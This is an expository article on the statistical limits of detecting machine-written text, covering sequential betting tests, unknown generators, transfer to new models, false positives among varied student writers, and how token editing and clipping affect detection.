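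The test works like a betting game with an imaginary starting wealth of 1. Each time the account posts, the algorithm draws a text from a pool of human writing and scores both with an existing detector. Before seeing the scores, it bets on the difference between them, based on earlier rounds, and it never stakes enough to go bankrupt. If the account's texts have the same average score as the pool, no betting strategy can expect to make money. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1% in that case. The algorithm declares the source a machine when the wealth reaches 100, and the 1% limit holds however many texts it checks. If each bet raised the wealth by 10%, reaching 100 would take 49 texts.

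Chen and Wang prove that the algorithm eventually detects any source whose average score differs from the pool's. Their bound on the expected waiting time has one term that grows roughly as 1/gap² and another that grows as 1/gap⁴, where the gap is the difference between the average scores, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by between four and sixteen. Two human writers can also have different averages, so Chen and Wang allow for a tolerance, ε, and the algorithm then tests for a gap larger than ε.

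The main experiments used 500 news items from the website of the 2024 Paris Olympics. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 wrote articles from the first 30 tokens of each item, and the human-written articles came from XSum, a collection of news articles. The experiments covered ten detector scores, most of them computed with small open models that had not written the texts, and repeated each test 1,000 times. When the algorithm was given the correct ε and the correct limit on score differences, the FPR stayed below the chosen level for every score, and the best scores identified the machine after about 100 articles. When it had to estimate both from the first few texts, most scores based on GPT-Neo took about 300 articles. The two RoBERTa classifiers and some scores based on Gemma-2B exceeded the permitted FPR at some settings because the estimated limit on score differences was too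 small. The wealth could therefore go negative, and Ville's inequality no longer applied.

The "correct" ε was the measured gap between the XSum articles and the human Olympic news. A moderator would not have that number, because measuring it requires knowing beforehand how the suspected source writes when it is human. The estimated ε came from splitting 20 XSum texts into two groups, so it reflects variation within one collection and could easily be too small for an unusual human writer. If it is too small, the guarantee covers chance variation in the sample but does not protect a person whose writing scores like a machine's.

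### Whether better models must become undetectable

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (Ganie, 2025) argues that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. Training a language model minimises its KL divergence from human text, so with enough data and capacity the model's distribution approaches the human one. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for the whole text. As the divergence goes to zero, so does the TV, and the smallest average error rises to 50%. Error-free detection is already impossible whenever people and models can produce the same text, so the important claim is that detectors will eventually do no better than chance.

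The inequality is correct, but it limits detection only when the divergence is very small. A 300-token text from a model with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 6 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a TV of at most 1.7, which is no limit because TV cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a TV below 0.1 at that length requires a divergence below 0.00007 nats per token, which means a perplexity within 0.007% of the lowest possible value. For a 3,000-token text, the divergence per token must be ten times smaller. A model that is closer to human writing than its predecessor, but not identical to human writing, increases the text length needed for reliable detection.

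Base models, meaning models before the later stages of training, are getting better at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses (cross-entropies) of OpenAI's base models. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

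These changes are large compared with the 0.02 in the detection example. The entropy of the test text is the same for every model, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers the KL divergence by 0.23 nats per token. GPT-3.5's base model was therefore at least 0.23 nats per token away from the test text, more than ten times the distance in the example. The newest model's divergence could be anywhere between 0 and 0.76, because nobody knows the entropy.

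The test text is also a problem because it is code from OpenAI's own software, some of which may be machine-written. A model's distance from a company's code is a different quantity from its distance from students' essays. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix correlate strongly across 19 open-weight models. A model that predicts code better therefore probably predicts prose better too, but the size of the improvement can't be inferred from the correlation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's test set is small and that a change of tokenizer between models may have distorted the comparison, since the loss is an average per token.

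The chatbots people use, though, are base models with further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. That stage rewards good answers, whether or not people would typically write them, and much of the recent progress came from it. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A model can therefore become much more capable without its base model getting much closer to human text.

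Reinforcement learning can even move a model away from human writing. Suppose a fifth of human answers to some question open with a direct summary, and raters slightly prefer those. Training to maximise the raters' approval may push the model to open every answer that way. People also write such answers, so a detector that uses only this habit catches just 5% of the model's single answers at a 1% FPR. With three independent answers, it can catch the model every time at the same FPR, because people would open all three with a summary only 0.8% of the time.

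Sampling settings also make a model's output differ from its training text. Suppose a base model has a KL divergence of exactly zero, and at some position people choose one word 80% of the time and another 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model chooses them 94% and 6% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats for that token, almost six times the 0.02 in the example. Top-p sampling, another common setting, discards the least likely tokens at each step. If people would choose a discarded token 3% of the time, only about one human text in 9,000 would avoid all of them over 300 tokens. Somebody who knew the model, prompt and settings could therefore show that nearly every human text of that length didn't come from the model.

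Base models could therefore come to write like their training text without chatbots coming to write like people. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that developers can choose how their models write, and that a model that helps people write better has no need to match the average human. Someone who wants to avoid detection does have a reason to match the average human. Ganie expects generators to adapt to detectors through fine-tuning on human styles and adversarial training, in which a model learns from the detector's verdicts. That would reduce the evidence the detector relies on, so its user would need more text or a different detector.

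## What changes when the generator is unknown

The likelihood-ratio rule requires the probabilities of one particular generator. A professor who doesn't know which chatbot a student used, or what the student typed into it, faces a family of possible generators, and the detector has to work for whichever one wrote the text. Schnell treats human writing as a family too, and points out that excellent separation between one human source and one generator is little evidence of separation between untested pairs. Keeping the human distribution fixed and known shows how much of the difficulty comes from the generator alone.

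The usual measure for a family of generators is the worst-case TPR, the TPR on the generator whose texts the detector catches least often. A detector with a worst-case TPR of 80% catches at least 80% of the texts from every generator in the family. An average TPR of 80% could include a generator whose texts the detector never catches.

### Two generators that average out to human writing

In the earlier example, people write four phrases, a, b, c and d, equally often. The AB generator, which is Generator 1 from that example, writes only a and b, and the CD generator writes only c and d. Each generator uses its two phrases equally often, so both have a TV of 0.5 from human writing. Flagging a and b catches every AB text at an FPR of 50% but catches no CD text.

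No other detection rule solves this problem. The TPR against the AB generator is the average of the rates at which the detector flags a and b, and the TPR against the CD generator is the average of the rates for c and d. The FPR is the average of all four rates, so it equals the average of the two TPRs. At an FPR of 1%, the lower TPR therefore cannot exceed 1%, which flagging 1% of texts at random also achieves.

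Longer texts make detection easier if one source writes the whole text. The AB generator writes only a's and b's, and the CD generator writes only c's and d's. A person's n phrases all fall in the same half of the alphabet with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ = 2^(1−n), which is 0.8% for eight phrases. A detector that flags every eight-phrase text that stays in one half therefore catches both generators every time, at an FPR of 0.8%.

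| Phrases in the text | FPR needed to catch every AB text | FPR needed to catch every AB and every CD text | Best TPR at 1% FPR, AB generator known | Best worst-case TPR at 1% FPR, AB or CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 64% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |

Not knowing which of the two generators to look for doubles the necessary false positive rate, and one more phrase halves it, exactly offsetting the increase.

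If a student uses both chatbots and flips a coin before each phrase to decide which one writes it, the text has exactly the human distribution, at any length. If the student instead fixes the order in advance, a detector given that order (AB, CD, CD, AB and so on) could catch every such text while flagging only one human text in 2ⁿ. But if the order is unknown, it could be any of 2ⁿ orders, and the average over all of them is again the human distribution, so the worst-case TPR never rises above the FPR.

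### The nearest mixtures

The halfway argument works for any two families. A mixture is a weighted average of distributions, such as a source that picks a generator by lottery and lets it write the text. A detector's TPR on a mixture is the weighted average of its TPRs on the members, so it is at least as high as the worst-case TPR. For the same reason, its FPR on a mixture of human sources is at most the worst-case FPR. The gap between the TPR and the FPR for any pair of distributions cannot exceed their TV, so

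worst-case TPR − worst-case FPR ≤ TV between any human mixture and any generator mixture

The bound is tightest for the two mixtures that are closest together. With one phrase, an equal mixture of the AB and CD generators matches the human distribution exactly, so the total variation distance (TV) and the best possible gap are both zero. With n phrases, every text from the equal mixture stays in one half of the alphabet. The mixture's TV from human writing is then 1 − 2^(1−n), and the half-alphabet rule achieves a gap of that size.

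The bound is reachable in general, which is much less obvious. Kraft published the theorem in 1955 and credited it to the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, state it as an equation:

smallest possible (worst-case FPR + worst-case miss rate) = 1 − TV between the nearest mixtures

The proof uses a minimax theorem, which can be read as a game. An opponent picks a mixture from each family, and a designer picks a detector. If the opponent moves first, the designer can use the likelihood-ratio rule for those two mixtures and get a gap equal to their TV. By the minimax theorem, the designer does just as well moving first, with one fixed detector against every member of both families. The same reasoning applies at a fixed FPR. With one human distribution, the best worst-case TPR at 1% FPR equals the lowest TPR that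 a likelihood-ratio detector gets when it is built for a mixture of the generators and tested on that same mixture.

The classical theorem requires the two families to share a dominating measure, meaning a single measure such that any set of measure zero has probability zero under every distribution in both families. Texts meet this condition because they are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so they can be listed, and counting them is such a measure. Larsson and colleagues repeat an example from outside text where the condition fails. One source always returns the same unknown number between 0 and 1, and the other draws a new number uniformly at random each time. The TV between the uniform source and every finite mixture of the fixed ones is 1, which would imply perfect detection if the theorem applied, yet a single number gives no information about which kind of source produced it.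 Two numbers are enough, because the fixed source repeats itself. Their theorem drops the condition by including certain limits of mixtures in the families.

The theorem appears in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) with an extra factor of two, which is wrong under that book's definition of TV. That version limits the gap between the TPR and the FPR to 0.25 when TV is 0.5, but flagging a and b against the AB generator gives a gap of 0.5. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses the theorem's easy half in another form: the larger of the two worst-case error rates is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is measured between any two mixtures.

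How much harder detection becomes when the generator is unknown therefore depends on the direction in which each generator in the family deviates from human writing, as well as how far. A mixture of generators that deviate in the same direction also deviates in that direction, but opposite deviations can cancel out.

### A finite list of candidate models

Suppose the professor can name k candidate generators and compute the probability each one assigns to a text. The simplest approach is to run one likelihood-ratio detector per candidate and flag a text if any detector flags it. The combined FPR is at most the sum of the separate FPRs, so setting each detector's FPR to 1%/k keeps the combined FPR at or below 1%.

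With the normal curves from the discussion of text length and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token for every candidate, the best detector for one known generator catches 98% of 500-token texts. For a list of 100 candidates, each detector works at an FPR of 0.01% and catches 77%. Catching 98% again takes about 860 tokens, or about 1,190 for a list of 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in the list adds roughly 350 tokens, so the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

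*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) models machine text as a mixture of language models, with no particular target model. An equal mixture of 100 models that includes the true generator gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the generator gives it. Using the mixture in place of the generator therefore lowers the log-likelihood ratio by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the text is.

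Radvand and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for a related task, deciding whether a text came from a list of banned models or a list of approved ones. Their test computes the text's perplexity under every model on both lists and chooses the list containing the model with the lowest value. It needs no human distribution because human authorship is not a possible answer, so it will assign even a human-written essay to one of the two lists.

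Radvand and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the KL divergence between any banned model and any approved model, averaged over the tokens of the text, stays above some minimum. Both error rates then fall exponentially with text length. The bound on the FPR has a term proportional to the number of banned models, and the bound on the miss rate has one proportional to the number of approved models. Longer texts can offset both terms, and the extra length needed grows only logarithmically with the number of models. The form of the bound is more useful than its numbers. For one banned model and one approved model that differ by 0.5 nats per token, with a smallest token probability of one in a billion, the printed formula requires about 2.4 million tokens to guarantee a 1% FPR. Radvand and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and their experiments used texts of 300 tokens.

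In those experiments, Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B), Falcon (7B) and Qwen (32B) each continued the openings of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages. The researchers treated each model in turn as the banned one and the other three as approved. The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. The test missed none of the texts from Llama 2 or Qwen. It missed none of Falcon's news texts and 4% of its Wikipedia texts, and 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts.

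The researchers attribute the difficulty to the similarity between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which belong to the same family, but their own figures suggest that this is only part of the cause. The test always assigns a text to the model with the lowest perplexity, so each text it misses for one model is a false positive for another. On news, it missed only texts by Llama 3, and Llama 2 and Falcon each had a false positive rate of 2%. The test must therefore have assigned about as many of the missed texts to Falcon, which is from an unrelated family, as to Llama 2.

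A list can cover the well-known chatbots, but every prompt defines a different generator. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. The logarithm of that number is 230 nats, which is the evidence in 11,500 tokens at 0.02 nats each. That is an upper limit on the extra text needed when the prompt is unknown, since many prompts lead to almost the same text and a few kinds of prompt account for most use. Still, nobody could compute that many probabilities, and a privately fine-tuned model would not be on the list. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* nevertheless treats the machine distribution as known in principle, because a detector's designers can query AI systems and characterise what they write.

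### One known model against everything else

The other test by Radvand and colleagues is for a user who knows only one model, A. Its default hypothesis is that something other than A wrote the text, so a false positive is a text wrongly attributed to A. The large family of possible sources is now in the default hypothesis, and the alternative hypothesis is only that A wrote the text.

The test compares the text's log-perplexity under A, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, with the average entropy of A's next-token probabilities. The entropy at each position is the expected value of −log p if A were choosing the next token. If A wrote the text, the two averages converge as the text gets longer. The test attributes the text to A when they differ by no more than a tolerance t.

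Suppose that at many positions A assigns probability 0.5 to "large", 0.25 to "big" and 0.25 to "huge". The surprise is 0.69 nats for "large" and 1.39 for each of the others, so text from A averages 1.04 at these positions. A writer who always uses "large" averages 0.69, and one who uses only "big" and "huge" averages 1.39. Over a long text, both averages fall well outside a small tolerance around 1.04.

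Another writer who uses "large" and "big" equally often and never "huge" also averages 1.04 nats, so the test will attribute the writer's texts to A no matter how long they are. A would avoid "huge" at 20 such positions in a row only 0.3% of the time, but the average surprise does not reflect this. Radvand and colleagues exclude such writers by assumption. Their bound on false positives covers only sources whose average surprise under A differs from A's entropy by more than a fixed margin, and t must be less than half of that margin. The bound on misses needs no such assumption, because it concerns only texts that A did write.

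They also guarantee a margin with high probability when the per-token KL divergence between the other source and A exceeds A's entropy. In the example, the divergence must exceed 1.04 nats per token, about fifty times the 0.02 used in the earlier calculations. Sources can meet the margin without meeting this condition, and the experiments suggest that much human writing does. With the FPR at or below 1%, the test detected 97% to 100% of the machine-written news texts, 90% to 100% of the stories and 72% to 96% of the Wikipedia-style passages. Llama 3, GPT-NeoX Erebus and Qwen each served as A, and the test had full access to their probabilities.

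That experiment compared A's texts only with human ones, so it does not show how often the test would attribute another model's text to A. The version of the test used there may be especially prone to this error. Every text began with 30 tokens from a human original, which shifted the scores, so the researchers dropped the lower limit and flagged any text whose difference was small enough. Another model's text would also be flagged if it were unusually predictable to A, as it might be when generated at a low temperature.

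A "not A" result is even easier to misread. The text may have come from a person, another model, or A itself with a prompt the tester did not know. If the professor at Adelphi had tested the essay against 50 chatbots and received 50 negative results, he could have ruled out only those 50, and only with the prompts and settings he had assumed. Running 50 tests would also give each honest student 50 chances of a false positive.

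### A family with no restrictions

If we make no assumptions about the generator, it could be any distribution over texts, including the human distribution itself. If it is the human distribution, every detector's true positive rate (TPR) equals its false positive rate (FPR), so no detector's worst-case TPR can exceed its FPR.

Excluding generators that are too close to human writing does not help. Suppose all possible human texts are divided into 1,000 groups of equal total probability, and each group has a generator that writes only the texts in that group, in the same proportions as people do. Each generator has a TV of 0.999 from human writing, and a detector built for a known one could catch all its texts at an FPR of 0.1%. But the average of all 1,000 is the human distribution, so a detector that has to work without knowledge of the generator has a worst-case TPR no higher than its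 FPR. The groups consist of complete texts, so the argument covers essays of any length. No company sells chatbots like these, but a detector guaranteed to work against every generator at a TV of 0.999 would have to handle them.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, determine exactly when detection is possible for a less extreme family. The family consists of one known model and every source that results from replacing a given average share of its tokens with anything at all. If any source in the family exactly matches an admissible human source, the worst-case FPR and the worst-case miss rate sum to at least 1 for every test and every text length. If none does, they construct a test for which both error rates go to zero as the text grows. Their proof assumes that the next token depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text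 and that the known model and every human source can produce the same tokens in the same contexts.

Statisticians studied the unrestricted problem long before language models, in goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether data fit one specified distribution without specifying an alternative. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that any such test does little better than flagging at random, except against a limited number of alternatives.

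His result concerns orthogonal alternatives, which deviate from the specified distribution in unrelated ways, so that evidence for one says nothing about another. In his model the evidence for each follows a normal curve, as in the earlier calculations on text length. For each alternative, take the amount by which the test's power exceeds its false positive rate, and square it. The sum of these squares over all orthogonal alternatives is at most

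FPR × (1 − FPR) × (e^(K²) − 1)

Here K measures how far each alternative is from the specified distribution. For a text of n tokens, K² equals 2n times the KL divergence per token. At 100 tokens and 0.02 nats per token, K is 2, and the best detector for a single known generator has a TPR of 37% at a 1% FPR. At that length, the squared gaps between TPR and FPR, summed over orthogonal generators, cannot exceed 0.53. A detector can therefore reach a TPR of 11%, ten points above the FPR, against at most 53 orthogonal generators, or a TPR of 2% against at most about 5,300. Since an unrestricted family contains infinitely many orthogonal generators, a detector has essentially no power against nearly all of them.

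The same inequality shows that, in this model, the text length needed for detection must grow at least logarithmically with the number of candidate generators. At 200 tokens, the best detector for one known generator has a TPR of 69%. If the generator could be any one of 10,000 orthogonal candidates, the worst-case TPR is at most 6.4%, even if the detector's designer knows every candidate's distribution perfectly. The limit on the sum grows exponentially with text length, so the number of generators that a detector can cover may also grow exponentially, but no finite length is enough to cover infinitely many.

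Many goodness-of-fit tests still eventually detect any fixed deviation as the data accumulate, but the amount of data needed depends on the deviation, and no single amount is enough for all of them. Janssen concludes that, since every test favours some alternatives, statisticians should find out which ones their tests favour and choose according to what matters in the experiment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common, compares the observed and expected shares of data below each value and is most sensitive to a shift in the median. Detector designers make a similar choice, often without saying so, when they pick the training texts or the statistic.

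A similar limit applies to recognising inputs from categories absent from a classifier's training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to do this for all distributions. Success depends on conditions that restrict which distributions can occur.

### Carrying a detector over to a new generator

Most users of detectors rely on transfer. Somebody builds a detector with texts from the models available at the time and then applies it to models that came later. The argument that keeps the TPR within TV of the FPR also limits how much the TPR can change from one generator to another:

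|TPR on the new generator − TPR on the old generator| ≤ TV between the two generators

If a detector catches 95% of the old model's texts, and the total variation distance between the old and new models' text distributions is 0.1, it catches at least 85% of the new model's texts. The false positive rate doesn't change, because the human texts are the same in both cases.

For long texts this guarantee is almost always empty. In the experiment with the four models, which used texts of only 300 tokens, 1 minus the FPR and the miss rate is a lower bound on the TV between each model and an equal mixture of the other three. This bound is 0.86 and 0.90 for Llama 3, and at least 0.96 in every other case. At a TV of 0.96, a detector could catch 95% of one model's texts and none of another's without violating the inequality.

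Even small differences between generators are enough to weaken a detector built for one of them. Two generators with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token, a twentieth of the value in the detection example, have a TV of about 0.38 over 500 tokens if the evidence is spread across many tokens. A minor model update or a different system prompt could easily change the output that much. Evidence accumulates over long texts, which makes generators easier to tell apart, just as it makes machine writing easier to tell from human writing.

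In practice, detectors do transfer to new generators to some extent. This is consistent with the inequality, which bounds the change in TPR for the worst possible detector. A particular detector gives each text a score, and its TPR depends only on the distribution of those scores. Its TPR can therefore change by at most the TV between the two generators' score distributions, which can be far smaller than the TV between their texts. In the earlier log-likelihood example, scores for 200-token machine passages had a mean of −3.00 and a standard deviation of 0.46. If a new model's scores had a mean of −3.10 and the same standard deviation, the TV between the two score distributions would be about 0.09. The detector's TPR could then change by at most about nine percentage points, even if another test could tell the two models' passages apart nearly every time.

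*Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector that uses a language model's internal representations, proves a limit on how much the detector's error rate can rise when the source of the text changes. The proof pairs texts from the original source with texts from the new one and measures the average distance between their features, the numbers from which the detector calculates its score. If this distance is small, most paired texts have similar scores, and few texts can change sides unless they are near the threshold. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and paired scores differ by 0.01 on average. At most 10% of the pairs can then differ by 0.1 or more. The error rate can therefore rise by at most 10 percentage points plus the share of original texts that scored within 0.1 of the threshold.

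When nobody has sampled a generator, nobody knows how far the features shift in its text, so detection relies on assuming that the shift is small. Radvand and colleagues, who use a stand-in model to score texts from inaccessible models, state the usual assumption that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. They cite comparisons of English news writing that support it, along with an exception for some basic word-form patterns in *New York Times*-style news. Whether the assumption holds for a particular detector and a particular new model has to be tested.

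A habit that generators share can help detect an unknown one, as a small change to the two-generator example shows. Suppose both generators write a fifth phrase, e, 20% of the time, and people never write it. The AB generator writes a and b 40% of the time each, and the CD generator does the same with c and d. Each generator still has a TV of 0.5 from human writing, but their average now has a TV of 0.2 instead of 0 because it includes e. A detector that flags only e catches 20% of single phrases from either generator with no false positives. It would do the same for a third generator that wrote e 20% of the time, without needing samples from it, but it would catch nothing from a generator that never wrote e.

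## Varied human writers and edited text

The calculations for an unknown generator treated human writing as a single known distribution. In practice the writer is as unknown as the generator. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth revision do not write from the same distribution. A professor who asks whether a student wrote an essay usually doesn't know how that student writes, so "a person wrote this" is a composite hypothesis too.

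An average FPR can hide large differences between writers. A detector with an FPR of 1% might flag 1% of each student's essays, or it might flag half of the essays by 2% of students and none by anyone else.

### Three bounds for a varied student body

In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, N.A. Garland of Griffith University in Australia gives each student a separate distribution and derives three limits from one inequality. The inequality, TPR ≤ FPR + TV, applies to each student separately, so

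student's FPR ≥ TPR − TV(student, generator)

The detector's only input is the text, so it flags machine-written essays at the same rate, the true positive rate (TPR), for every student.

Suppose a share s of students are within a distance d of the generator. Each of them has an FPR of at least TPR − d, and nobody's FPR can be below zero. Averaging over all students gives

average FPR ≥ s × (TPR − d)

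In Garland's illustration, 10% of students are within a TV of 0.05 of the generator and the detector has a TPR of 80%. Those students have an FPR of at least 75%, so the average FPR across all students is at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each write and submit one essay, the detector wrongly flags about 750 or more. The same inequality means that a university that wants an average FPR of 1% here cannot have a TPR above 0.05 + 0.01/0.10 = 15%. If only 1% of students were that close to the generator, the inequality would put no limit on the TPR.

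A university may instead promise that no student will face an FPR above some cap. The nearest writer then sets the limit for everyone:

TPR ≤ cap + TV(nearest writer, generator)

If a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is capped at 1% for every student, and even one student's writing is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of the machine's, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays. A cap for every student may therefore leave the detector almost useless. Capping only the average FPR at 1% gives an unusual writer very little protection. If there is one such student among 10,000, a detector could flag every essay by that student and add just 0.01 percentage points to the average.

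The limit from the nearest writer can still be too high. This happens when the roles in the AB and CD example are swapped, so that one student writes only a and b, another writes only c and d, and the generator writes all four phrases equally often. Each student is at a TV of 0.5 from the generator, so with a 1% cap on the false positive rate, the formula gives a TPR limit of 51%. The theorem on nearest mixtures lowers the limit to 1%, because the average of the two students' distributions is exactly the generator's distribution.

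Garland's third bound uses such a pool. The average FPR in a group of students equals the rate at which the detector flags texts drawn from the group's pooled writing, so

group's average FPR ≥ TPR − TV(pooled group, generator)

A detector with a TPR of 80% must have an average FPR of at least 50% in a group whose pooled writing has a TV of 0.3 from the machine text. Garland extends this to the whole university by weighting each group's bound by its size, but in the printed formula a negative bound for one group can cancel a positive bound for another. If a fifth of students are in a group with a TV of 0.3 and the rest are in a group with a TV of 0.95, the formula gives −2%. An FPR can't be negative, so the second group's bound should be set to zero, which makes the overall bound 10%.

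### How much students and generators overlap

The inequalities hold for any detector whose only input is a single text. Their practical importance depends on the overlap, which nobody has measured. Garland acknowledges this and describes the 10% and the 0.05 as illustrative values, chosen to produce false positive rates similar to those other researchers had reported.

The paper's argument that the values are plausible is weaker than its mathematics. It bases the share of students whose writing is close to the generator's on the high error rates of existing detectors on essays by second-language writers. Those errors show that the detectors give overlapping scores to human and generated essays, but the essays themselves may still differ. Schnell cites a study in which detectors built for one exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly.

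Garland starts from estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for the distance between pooled human writing and GPT-3, treats the pooled distance as an upper limit for the students closest to the generator, and concludes that values below 0.1 are plausible for some of them. But according to the paper's own appendix, pooling writers can only lower the distance, so the pooled value is at most the average of the individual ones. The students who write only a and b or only c and d are an extreme case, with a pooled distance of 0 and individual distances of 0.5. Some students may well be closer to the generator than the pool is, but a pooled distance of 0.3 does not show that any are. The paper also gives the estimates as values for 300-token passages, although the GPT-3 experiments described earlier used 100 tokens or fewer and produced only lower bounds.

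A distance of 0.05 over a whole essay would also be very small. If the evidence is spread across many tokens, as in the normal curves used earlier, a student that close to the generator over 500 tokens would differ from it by about 0.000016 nats per token, less than a thousandth of the 0.02 in the detection example. One person seems unlikely to come that close, because their habits and interests affect every paragraph. A pool of many people could come closer, which makes the group bound the most relevant of the three.

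Essays written before ChatGPT's release offer a check on the average bound. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran commercial detectors on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 almost certainly wrote without a chatbot, since the 2022 deadline fell one day after the release. At its strictest setting, the detector GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of their essays each year, compared with 29.4% of essays in 2025.

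GPTZero's TPR on the essays that applicants wrote with AI in 2025 was therefore at least 29.4%, provided that it still rarely flagged human essays. The TPR would be 29.4% if every applicant had used AI for every essay, and higher if some had not. If 10% of the earlier applicants had written within a TV of 0.05 of those AI essays, GPTZero would have flagged at least 0.10 × (0.294 − 0.05) = 2.4% of the earlier essays, eight times the highest rate it showed. Garland's illustration does not fit these applicants, but it might fit other writing. Admissions essays are personal, and Garland expects more overlap in constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an assigned article, where students and models have fewer ways to differ.

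Measuring the overlap directly would require human probabilities. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for two language models by querying both, and applies the method to two software packages running the same model. When the exact probabilities H(x) and M(x) are available, one can estimate the total variation distance (TV) by generating texts x from M, computing 1 − H(x)/M(x) for each, replacing negative values with zero and averaging the results. With 400 texts, the standard error is at most 0.025. A student cannot supply H(x), and 400 attempts at the same essay would not be independent samples because the student would remember earlier ones.

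Researchers could collect essays that many students wrote under supervision on one task, generate essays on the same task, and train the best classifier they can. Like the earlier classifier experiments, this would give only a lower bound on TV, and Garland notes that the FPR bounds require an upper bound. A classifier that is right 60% of the time is compatible with a TV of either 0.2 or 0.9. If TV is 0.2, a detector with a TPR of 80% would have to flag at least 60% of the group's essays, but if TV is 0.9, the bound does not limit that detector's FPR. Training a language model on the students' essays and using its probabilities for H(x) does not solve the problem, because the error in those probabilities depends on the unknown entropy of the students' writing. Garland therefore recommends measuring each group's FPR on essays known to be human.

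### Editing machine text into human text

Human variety also makes machine text easier to disguise, because an editor only has to make it resemble one person's writing. Li and colleagues study varied writers and editing together, using the family described earlier, in which an editor replaces a share of one known model's tokens. The editor replaces the token at each position with probability ε, and the choice of replacement may depend on the preceding text. The human class contains a next-token distribution for each admissible writer in each context.

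Suppose that in some context the generator writes "however" 80% of the time and "but" 20%, while a certain person writes "however" 40% of the time and "but" 60%. If an editor replaces a random quarter of the generator's tokens, "however" still appears at least 60% of the time, which is more often than the person writes it. If the editor replaces a random half, always with "but", then "however" falls to 40% and "but" rises to 10% + 50% = 60%, which exactly matches the person's distribution.

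Replacement can add probability to any token, but the generator's contribution never falls below (1 − ε) times its original value. The disguise therefore works only if (1 − ε) × M(token) is no greater than H(token) for every token in every context. Call R the largest value of M(token)/H(token) for a given writer. The smallest share of replaced tokens that can erase the difference is then

ε = 1 − 1/R

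If the generator never gives a token more than 1.25 times the human probability (R = 1.25), replacing 20% of tokens can be enough to make the text match human writing. The share is 50% for an R of 2 and 90% for an R of 10. In a varied population, the boundary depends on the writer with the smallest R. If three writers have values of 10, 2 and 1.25, replacing 20% of the tokens can make the text match the third writer. No detector can then catch the edited text without falsely flagging that writer's work, however long the text is. Below the boundary, the test that Li and colleagues construct requires knowledge of the human class and of ε, and they do not say how long a text it needs.

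The boundary assumes an editor who replaces tokens without regard to what the generator wrote at each position, so it does not give a safe amount of editing for someone who can look for telltale words in a finished draft. Suppose, with independent tokens, that a generator uses one word 2% of the time, people use it 0.2% of the time, and they otherwise write alike. R is 10, so the model of editing requires 90% replacement. A person who searches for that word and swaps nine out of ten occurrences changes only 1.8% of the text.

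### Clipping extreme token scores

Many detectors average a score over all tokens, so a small share of unusual words can change the result. Suppose the score is a token's log probability, machine text averages −2, human text averages −3, and the detector flags any text that averages above −2.5 as machine-generated. An editor replaces 5% of the tokens in a machine text with odd words that score −15. The average falls to 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−15) = −2.65, and the detector misses the text.

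Clipping raises any token score below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of −6, the edited text averages 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−6) = −2.2, and the detector flags it again. People also use odd words, so clipping removes some evidence of human authorship. If 4% of a person's tokens score below −6, with an average of −8, clipping raises that person's average from −3 to −2.92. Clipping therefore widens the gap between the edited machine text and the human text from 0.35 to 0.72. In Li and colleagues' analysis, clipping is sure to widen the worst-case gap when the share of replaced tokens is larger than the share of human tokens that fall below the floor.

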